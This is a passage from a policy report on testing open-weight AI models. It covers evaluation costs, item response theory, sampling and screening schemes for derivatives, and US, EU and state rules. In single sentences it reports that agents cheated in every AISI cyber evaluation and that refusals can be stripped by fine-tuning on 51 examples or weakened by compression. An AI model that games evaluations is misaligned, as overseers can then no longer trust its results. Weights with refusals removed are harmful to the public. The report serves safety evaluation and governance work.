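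Many compressed copies may not need a separate test. When two people convert the same model with the same software and settings, they should usually get the same parameters, and a computer can check whether they did. One test result could then cover both copies. This might greatly reduce the number of tests needed for the roughly 28,000 GGUF conversions of Qwen models that Qwen didn't publish itself.

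### Safety cards that expire when the model changes

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a way to stop people from treating an original model's results as results for a modified copy. They examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and counted 376 (75%) with safety information. This count is generous because they searched for keywords, and the keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included any word beginning with "capabilit".

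The proposed alternative is a separate safety card. On it, the developer names the models that the released model came from or learned from, describes its safety training, and reports how it responded to direct requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks. Benchmark scores are optional. The card applies only to the exact release it describes. Anyone who publishes a modified version may refer to the original card but may not copy it word for word, and must update or replace it with new evaluations.

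The template is unclear about when this duty begins. One passage applies it to every "fine-tuned or redistributed" model, which would include an exact duplicate, even though that needs no new test. Another requires new safety tests only after significant modifications but doesn't define "significant". Quantization isn't on the template's list of changes that require a new evaluation, though it might count as redistribution.

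Enforcing the duty would be harder than defining it. Chae and colleagues want to build the card into a revised version of Apache 2.0, the most common licence for these models. But they acknowledge that model weights may not qualify for copyright, that American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms a website merely links to, and that developers can't monitor what happens to their models after release. A new licence also wouldn't apply to models already released. About 61% of the 500 use permissive licences, which generally can't be revoked.

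Hosting platforms have more power because they can refuse to list a model. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms ask users to acknowledge safety information before downloading, collect reports of misuse, give well-documented models more visibility, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. None of these measures would force an uploader to test a model. A platform could also reject uploads without a completed model card. Software could check that the card was complete and not copied from the original model's, but it couldn't verify a claim that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A hobbyist with no means of testing might invent a figure or post the model on a site that doesn't require a card.

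A more realistic approach would let uploaders leave the test results blank and have the platform mark the copy as untested. Hugging Face already records which model many copies came from, so it could show the original's results beside a warning that they don't apply to the copy. The uploader would only have to say honestly where the model came from. The platform or a public institute could then run its own comparison on the few copies that people download heavily.

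## What testing costs, and how to test many models on a limited budget

A comparison like that can be very cheap when the model is small. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional language sways models' decisions by sending 16,564 prompts to eight models, for a total of $5.35. About 2,000 of those prompts cost three or four cents on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters and $2.72 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Agent tests cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of programming tasks, cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

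These figures cover only computing. Somebody also has to write the test, grade the answers and look into odd results, which can cost much more than running the model.

### What each part of an evaluation costs

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimated the cost of creating GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office work in 44 occupations. Each occupation has 30 tasks, and an average of five people reviewed each task:

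cost = 44 occupations × 30 tasks × 5 reviews × (109 ÷ 60) hours × hourly wage

They estimated the cost at $566,296, or about $47 an hour, using the average wage in each occupation. They have low-to-medium confidence in this figure and think the true cost was probably higher, because they left out the time spent drafting the tasks. The 109 minutes is also a stand-in, because it is the time people took to review a model's answer rather than a task.

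Wan and colleagues had language models write at least 50 questions for each of 43 occupations, which they estimate cost less than $1,000. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better, partly because they test whether a model can use tools and produce finished work. An institute that needs expert-written questions can spread the cost over many models. A $566,296 test would add about $113,000 to the cost of evaluating each model if the institute used it on five models, but only about $566 if it used it on 1,000.

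Running costs vary widely between models. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run of its simulated network attack costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs per model would cost about $850, $460 and $12. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI used hosts other than the developers for the open-weight models, so it may have paid different prices.

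The $85 figure also depends on a discount for repeated text. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of new input, $25 per million tokens of output and 50 cents per million tokens of input that the company has already processed and stored. A hundred million tokens of new input would cost $500, so most of the tokens in AISI's estimate must be repeated input charged at the discounted rate. A tester whose host offers no discount could pay several times as much for the same run.

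Costs vary just as much on other agent tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Its 242 runs cost about $46,000. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

Grading by people is expensive because the cost recurs with every model. A reviewer who is paid $47 an hour and takes 109 minutes per answer costs about $86 per answer, so grading one model's answers to all 1,320 GDPval tasks would cost about $113,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 could grade 2,000 short answers for a few dollars, judging by its $2.72 bill for a similar number of prompts. That is still roughly 70 to 90 times the cost of getting the answers from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. People would also have to check a sample of the grades, because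 model graders make consistent mistakes.

Expert time is the hardest cost to reduce. If an expert charges $100 an hour, a 20-hour attempt at AISI's simulated attack would cost $2,000, as much as 43 runs of GLM-5.2. Experts also need to read what the agents did, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had agents convert neuroscience data for reuse, and a typical run with Claude Code took 180 steps. Checking 50 runs of that length would mean reading 9,000 steps.

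### Why falling prices don't lower the bill

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed about the same or rose.

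These trends are compatible because newer models are larger and reason for longer. If the price per token falls by a factor of ten but the new leading model uses 100 times as many tokens as the old one, testing it costs ten times as much.

An institute's computing costs should therefore grow if it tests only frontier models and shrink if it tests models at a fixed level of ability. The saving may be modest for weak models, though. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7 for the lowest. Testing a small model on short questions already costs only a few cents in computing, so most of the remaining cost is staff time, which doesn't get cheaper when chips improve.

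### Hosting very large models

Testers can pay to use a closed model by the token, and they can run a small open-weight model on one graphics card. A very large open-weight model is harder to run because its weights have to stay loaded on many chips at once.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and is slow and uses a lot of tokens, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so testers would need three servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the three servers would cost about $1,700 a day, even when the chips were idle while testers fixed a bug.

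The chips also have to work together. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it divides many of its parameters into blocks and uses only some of them for each token. When these blocks are on different chips, the chips have to exchange data constantly. Moonshot published some of its own software for this with the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That should help other hosts, but they still have to install it and check that it works.

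A commercial host can spread the cost of chips over many customers. CAISI began looking for one on 24 February 2026 with NIST's notice *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), which listed seven requirements. The company would have to host new models within a few business days of release, keep no record of the tests, and increase capacity quickly without making CAISI reserve it all in advance. It would also need a checklist for confirming it was running each model correctly.

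On 10 March NIST published a revised notice with three more requirements. The first was "raw" prompting, without the template that normally marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. This would let testers write the beginning of a model's answer and see whether the model continues it, as Kaya did with compressed models. The second was direct access to the chips for any kind of work, which would presumably allow CAISI to retrain models as well as question them. The third was a set of security rules, including one that all equipment and data stay in the United States. These rules probably reduce the number of companies that could do the job.

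The notice was market research and didn't commit NIST to buying anything, although NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June. CAISI used its own cloud servers for its July assessment of GLM-5.2.

### Item response theory

Testers can also save money by asking fewer questions. If 34 earlier models have all answered a question correctly, the 35th probably will too, so its answer adds little information. Item response theory, which CAISI uses to combine benchmark results, can also help testers work out which questions are worth asking. In its simplest form, each model has one ability, each question has one difficulty, and only the gap between them matters:

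probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, with a separate set of estimates for cyber tasks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because every shared question helps put them on a common scale.

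On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model with a 50% chance of completing a task has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91% (10 ÷ 11). Another 400 points would make the odds 100 to 1, or about 99%.

A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A chart caption in The Decoder's article on Kimi K3's cyber tests describes it as a tenfold jump in probability, which would turn 50% into 500%. That description is nearly right only for tasks that a model almost always fails. For example, an extra 400 points would raise a 1% chance to about 9%.

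The same formula shows how much a question helps to measure a model's ability. If p is the model's chance of success, the information from one question is p × (1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and only about 0.02 when p is 98%. The standard error of the estimated ability, before conversion to CAISI's points, is roughly

1 ÷ √(sum of p × (1 − p) over all the questions)

If a model has an even chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, the standard error of its estimated ability is about 49 points on CAISI's scale. If it has a 98% chance on each, the standard error is about 175 points, and testers would need about 640 such questions to match the precision of the 50 well-chosen ones. Testers don't know a new model's ability beforehand, but they can start with questions of medium difficulty and choose harder or easier ones based on its answers.

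Once testers know a model's approximate ability and the difficulty of the tasks it wasn't given, they can calculate its chance of solving each one and average the results. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from only some of the tasks.

This works badly when one number can't describe a model's ability. A small model fine-tuned on security work might solve hard cyber tasks but fail easy history questions. A model that has memorised some answers would also have an odd pattern of results. Testers can look for such patterns by comparing a model's answers with the formula's predictions. A model that fails many easy questions but solves several very hard ones may need a closer look, even if its average is ordinary.

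### Reusing other models' answers

Testing organisations often keep the answers that earlier models gave. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) used these answers in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* to predict a new model's score from a small number of questions. Their software converts each answer into a list of numbers and uses these to place models that answered similarly close together on a map. It then learns from the earlier models how position on the map relates to score. The new model answers a few questions, and the software predicts its score on the full test from its position and its score on those questions.

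They tried this with up to 95 models on four benchmarks. Each time, they left out the new model's whole family, so the software couldn't rely on a close relative. The table shows the average error in points out of 100:

| Benchmark | No questions, guess the average | 16 questions: plain score | 16 questions: item response theory | 16 questions: cached answers | 64 questions: plain score | 64 questions: item response theory | 64 questions: cached answers |
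|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 13.1 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Translation | 4.9 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 23.4 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Helm and colleagues report that their cached-answer method can cut the number of questions by more than a factor of ten, but this is true mostly for rough estimates. On the law benchmark, the method did slightly better with one question than a plain score did with 16. However, its error was still 9.0 points, and guessing the average of the earlier models without asking any questions would have given an error of 9.3. On the medical benchmark, ordinary scoring would need roughly 80 questions to match the method's accuracy with 64, so the method reduces the number of questions by only about a fifth.

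The method did worse than plain scoring on mathematics at 64 questions, and a badly chosen set of very few questions could make it do worse on other subjects too. Testers can reduce this risk by trying many sets on the earlier models and keeping the one that best predicts their known scores. The method also may not work for a model that is much better than all the earlier ones, because the software has no comparable model to learn from. This matters less for small models and derivatives, which are rarely better than everything before them.

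Item response theory did very badly on translation, probably because its simplest form assumes that answers are right or wrong, while this benchmark gives partial credit.

Testers could save even more on a derivative by starting from the original model's results. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) describe a Bayesian method for combining earlier evidence with new results and calculating how uncertain the combined estimate is. They suggest using a base model's results as the earlier evidence for a fine-tuned copy, or an uncompressed model's results for a compressed one. Testers can add trials until the estimate is precise enough.

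Combining the original model's results with a compressed copy's could be dangerous when estimating refusal rates. Suppose the original refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and the copy refused only 8 of 20. If testers give every result equal weight and start with no other assumptions, they estimate the copy's refusal rate as (95 + 8 + 1) ÷ (100 + 20 + 2), or 85%. Using only the copy's results gives about 40%. Some of Kadadekar's compressed copies had drops this large, so testers should use the original's results mainly to estimate general capability.

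### Smaller test suites for agents

Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, but each task can cost several dollars to run. Ndzomga looked for tasks that testers could drop, using results from eight benchmarks, 33 agent programs and more than 70 model set-ups. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, a rule that follows from the same reasoning as item response theory about how much information a task provides.

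The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks where it was usable. Ndzomga estimates that this would save a median of about $447 out of roughly $720 per agent across the six benchmarks with cost data. The agents stayed in nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. An unlucky random choice of the same number of tasks could lower the correlation to 0.54.

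The reduced suites were much worse at predicting scores. In the easiest check, the best selection methods explained 90% of the variation in full scores, but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar program and 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the rule when somebody needs to know an agent's absolute capability. The rule also failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark with only four tasks in the middle range. On any benchmark, testers first have to run about five to ten agents on every task to choose which tasks to keep, and a sudden jump in capability can make that choice out of date.

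The rule also drops the hardest tasks, which is a bigger problem when testing for dangerous capabilities. Testers who removed every task with a low success rate would have missed Kimi K3's one complete run through AISI's simulated network. A reduced suite is a reasonable way to decide which models to test more thoroughly, but it can't show that a model is below a danger limit.

Testers can also cut individual runs short. The software in *EarlyEval* monitors an agent as it works, predicts whether it will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is certain enough. This should work well when an agent is clearly repeating the same steps. But it could stop an agent just before a rare success, so testers looking for the worst a model can do should let a sample of the runs it predicts will fail continue.

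### Choosing which models to test

Nobody will test all of the 200,000 or more text-generation models on Hugging Face, even at a few dollars per model. Testers can draw a sample, but the right sample depends on the question they want to answer.

Suppose an institute tests 300 models drawn at random from 200,000 and none fails. If the failure rate were p, the chance of no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the institute can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the 200,000 models would fail. The Bayesian method that Hariri and colleagues recommend gives almost the same limit if the testers start with no assumptions about the rate.

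But 1% of 200,000 is 2,000 models. If exactly one of the 200,000 were dangerous, the sample would have only a 0.15% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of including it, the institute would have to test 190,000 models.

A random sample would also consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses. If text-generation models follow the pattern in Hugging Face's mid-year count, about 257 of the 300 would have fewer than 200 downloads each.

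The institute could instead make each model's chance of selection proportional to its downloads. Finding no failures in 300 draws would then mean that failing models account for less than about 1% of downloads, which is closer to what matters for everyday harm. This would also take fewer tests, because some models would be drawn several times but need testing only once. If the 200 most popular models account for half of all downloads, as they did across Hugging Face in the spring, about half of the draws would come from those 200. The institute would have to leave out models that can't generate text, and automated downloads would still distort the sample. The sample would also probably miss a dangerous model that only a few people had downloaded.

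Risk-targeted sampling is better for finding such models. Testers pick models with warning signs, such as "uncensored" in the name, training data about biology or hacking, a compression method that has weakened refusals in other models, or an unusually capable original model. This should find more failures per test, but the failure rate in the sample is a poor estimate of the rate among models in general.

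They can still estimate the overall rate if they also test some models without warning signs and count each group separately. In another illustration, 5,000 of the 200,000 models have a warning sign. The institute tests 200 of these and 40 fail, then tests 100 of the other 195,000 and one fails. The raw failure rate is 41 out of 300, or nearly 14%. Weighted by the size of each group, it is

(5,000 × 20% + 195,000 × 1%) ÷ 200,000 ≈ 1.5%

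This estimate is shaky because it depends mostly on a single failure. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5% among the models without warning signs, which would mean more than 10,000 failing models. Most of the danger could therefore be outside the targeted group, even though each model in that group is far more likely to fail.

### Cheap screening followed by deep tests

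An institute could combine these methods by screening many models cheaply and testing only the suspicious ones in depth. Suppose it wants to cover 2,000 models a year, each of which runs on a single server. It might use software to remove exact duplicates, then choose 1,000 models by number of downloads, 700 by warning signs and 300 at random.

The screening test would have perhaps 2,000 short prompts. Some would be medium-difficulty questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, to see whether the model answers well enough to be a concern. Others would be harmful requests and similar-sounding legitimate ones. If the model is an altered copy, the institute would give the original the same requests. An altered copy that never refuses but answers few of the knowledge questions correctly doesn't need an expensive test for catastrophic misuse. A model that answers many of them correctly may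 need one even if it refuses every harmful request, because its users can remove the refusals. If the screening showed signs of everyday harms, such as bad medical advice, the institute would run a different kind of deep test.

The costs here are assumptions, roughly in line with the prices above. Screening costs $50 per model, with $10 for computing and grading and $40 for staff time. A deep test costs $15,000, which covers 100 hours of expert time at $100 an hour and $5,000 of computing. Writing and updating the screening test costs $100,000 a year.

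Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 models are dangerous. The screening misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless models, and a deep test misses 10% of the dangerous models it examines. The institute could lower the threshold for flagging a model. The screening would then miss only 5% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The table compares both thresholds with giving every model a deep test.

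| | High bar for flagging | Low bar for flagging | Deep tests for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models reaching a deep test | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Harmless models reaching a deep test | 40 | 198 | 1,980 |
| Dangerous models found | About 14 | About 17 | 18 |
| Dangerous models missed | About 6 | About 3 | 2 |
| Total cost | $1.04 million | $3.46 million | $30 million |

With the high bar, the scheme finds 72% of the dangerous models for about a tenth of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. Lowering the bar costs an extra $2.4 million and finds about three more dangerous models, or roughly $900,000 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed model could do. The money could be well spent on finding a model that gives serious help with biological weapons, but wasted on finding one that writes phishing emails, since so many models already do that.

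The institute can still use the 300 random models to estimate how common dangerous models are in the wider population, but it has to allow for those its tests miss. If it found no dangerous models among the 300, a 28% overall miss rate would raise the 95% upper limit from about 1% to about 1.4%.

The main difficulty is that nobody would know the miss rate in advance. Giving deep tests to a few models that passed the screening wouldn't help much in estimating it. With the high bar, only four of the 1,944 unflagged models would be dangerous, so ten extra deep tests, costing $150,000, would have about a 2% chance of including one of them.

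It would be cheaper to put models already known to be dangerous through the screening. The institute could prepare 50 altered models in secure conditions, or reuse ones from earlier deep tests, and mix them in with the others. Screening them would cost $2,500, which the two screening totals in the table include, although making them would cost more. If the screening caught 40 of the 50, the true catch rate for models of that kind would probably be between 66% and 90%. The rate for real uploads could be lower, because the institute would make the kinds of dangerous model it had already thought of. It should add examples whenever a deep test or an outside researcher finds a new kind.

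## Which models current laws and government programmes cover

An institute could run a screening scheme like that under existing law, because anyone may download and test an open-weight model. But a download doesn't provide access before release, the developer's own test results, or any guarantee that the developer tested the model, so legal duties matter for these. Governments have attached such duties to a small group of models, which they choose in different ways. The US testing framework covers models based on how good they are at hacking, while the European Union and several American states mainly go by the amount of computation used in training.

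### The US testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed federal agencies to set up voluntary testing of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

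In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners. News reports usually describe them as coming before public release, which could be weeks later. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model, and it doesn't mention open weights.

The exemption for open weights comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards and presented to companies on 4 August. The White House hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore knows only what people familiar with the meeting told reporters.

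Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest description of the framework. It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

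Reporters described the exemption differently. Ramkumar (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers open models made by US companies. A Bloomberg story in the Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, is about Chinese open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the vetting wouldn't apply to any open-weight models.

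These accounts are consistent if the framework covers only closed models from American companies, as Ramkumar describes it. It would then exclude every open-weight model, wherever it came from, and the reporters would just have emphasised different consequences.

Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an exempt model might later need review if its capabilities increased sharply.

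It also isn't clear how the exemption works before release. According to Axios, the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". That wording doesn't specify what officials may ask for while the weights are still private, when a bad test result would be most useful. A company can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. An American model released that way might count as closed on the day of the review and open two weeks later, and none of the reports explains how officials would treat it.

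The framework has no minimum company size, so in principle it would cover a start-up whose closed model was exceptionally good at hacking. In practice it will probably affect very few companies. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part but thought that even Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to.

A smaller company can't easily tell whether its models are covered. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the government will share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models are included. A developer that isn't sure can ask the government, but it first needs a reason to suspect that its model might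 qualify.

### Testing exempt models

Neither the order nor the exemption stops an agency from downloading a Chinese open-weight model and testing it, although the headline in The Straits Times could give the impression that the US government won't test such models. The exemption only means that nobody expects developers to submit them. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 twelve days before the White House meeting, and CAISI published another, of GLM-5.3, six weeks after it.

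CAISI can also make its own agreements with companies. In May 2026, before Trump signed the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for tests led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Such an agreement could include a model whose weights the company plans to publish.

It is unclear how much of this testing will continue. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the staff of CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. If it keeps testing open-weight models in private, the tests may help government agencies but will give no assurance to the people who download the models.

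A voluntary framework was unlikely to bring in Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the government. The administration has instead considered measures aimed at Americans who use or host Chinese models. In 2025 it considered an order that would have let US companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That could have led to a lot of private testing, since hosts would be unlikely to accept liability for models they hadn't examined.

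More recently, the Trump administration has considered requiring US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Customers would learn where the model came from but not whether anybody had tested it. As of 18 November, the administration hadn't restricted Chinese models.

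### The September Accord and its auditors

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

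Under the Accord, each company agreed to monitor its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for signs that they might break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that this monitoring works, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, although its text allows that governments may later write its measures into law.

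According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by then.

The Accord could bring outside checks to some open-weight models that the August framework leaves out. Every signatory except Anthropic has published model weights, if xAI's are counted as SpaceX's, and press accounts of the Accord mention no exemption for open models. But the commitments concern frontier models, so they probably don't cover a small model like Gemma 4 E2B. No start-ups, hosting platforms or large Chinese developers signed.

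Unlike a testing institute, the auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, so hiring one doesn't mean that each of the company's models gets an outside test. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the Accord doesn't set a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. So two auditors could approve two companies on the basis of very different tests. The audits' value to the public will depend on what the auditors can examine and publish.

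### The EU's general-purpose model rules

European law applies to many more models, and developers can't opt out. The AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that making a model available for download counts as putting it on the market.

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. It says this amount of computation is typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the usual formula, a model of that size reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly seven times the threshold. The criterion is only a guide,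 so a model that meets it may still be too specialised to count, and one that doesn't may count if it can do a wide enough range of tasks.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the Act, lists four main duties for providers:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
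- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

An open-weight model can be exempt from the documentation duties, but only if its provider publishes the weights, architecture and information about use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. A model with downloadable weights might not qualify if its licence prohibits military use, as Meta's did, or charges large companies.

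The law gives the provider of a closed 8-billion-parameter model a reason to record its evaluation results, because the authorities may ask for them. The exemption frees the provider of an equally capable open-source model from this duty, even though that provider can't correct copies people have already downloaded. The open-source provider still has to publish the training-data summary, which could help outside testers guess whether their questions were in the training data. Neither provider has to run any particular safety test.

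### When an open-source model loses the exemption

The EU's AI Act is much stricter about models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out that the Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it can argue that its model isn't that capable.

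Providers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, although theft protection makes little sense once the weights are public. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open-source licence alone isn't a sufficient reason to exempt a provider from these duties.

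Small models will almost never reach this threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens. Some very large mixture-of-experts models may fall short too, because only the parameters they use for each token count towards the computation. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

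This is below the threshold, even though the model is far too large for a home computer and could be among the best open-weight models. The Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. To do so, it needs evidence that the model's capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the leading models. Tests like AISI's and CAISI's are an obvious source of that evidence.

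Designation probably can't help with a small model that gives bad medical advice in Hausa, or one that writes convincing phishing emails. A model can be designated only if it is comparable to the most advanced ones, and a much weaker model could still be harmful.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model usually takes on none of these duties. The Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that means training it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens uses one fifty-thousandth of that.

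A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this threshold as a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the fixed threshold is about 206 billion tokens, which is far below 5 trillion but still two thousand times the size of the fine-tuning run.

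A modifier who passes the limit has to document only the modification, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The Commission set a high limit so that most people could build on existing models without regulatory work, and it describes cases above the limit as exceptional. But Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to remove a model's refusals, and editing weights directly, merging two models or quantizing one may need no training. People who upload altered copies will therefore almost never become providers under this rule. The original developer remains responsible for its own release but not for changes others make to it.

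### What the EU can enforce now

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish violations until 2 August 2026. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and order it to withdraw or recall a model.

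The Commission's power to demand information is probably its most useful one for open-weight models. The Commission can test the weights itself, but only the developer can provide its internal results or explain what it filtered out of the training data. A recall order would do much less once people have downloaded copies.

The European Commission's AI Office describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it will use formal powers where those aren't enough. It may not have the staff to do much more than hold discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030.

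Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This matters more for small models than for frontier ones, because people keep downloading and modifying small models for years after their release. Llama-3.2-1B, which had the most derivatives in Han and Takahashi's ranking, dates from 2024. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but that delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

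### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, only state laws impose binding rules specifically on developers of frontier models, and their computing threshold is ten times the EU's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. It does not exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy.

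The law requires more of large companies. Every frontier model developer must publish basic information when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a safety framework and explain how it assesses catastrophic risks. This includes disclosing the extent to which it used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

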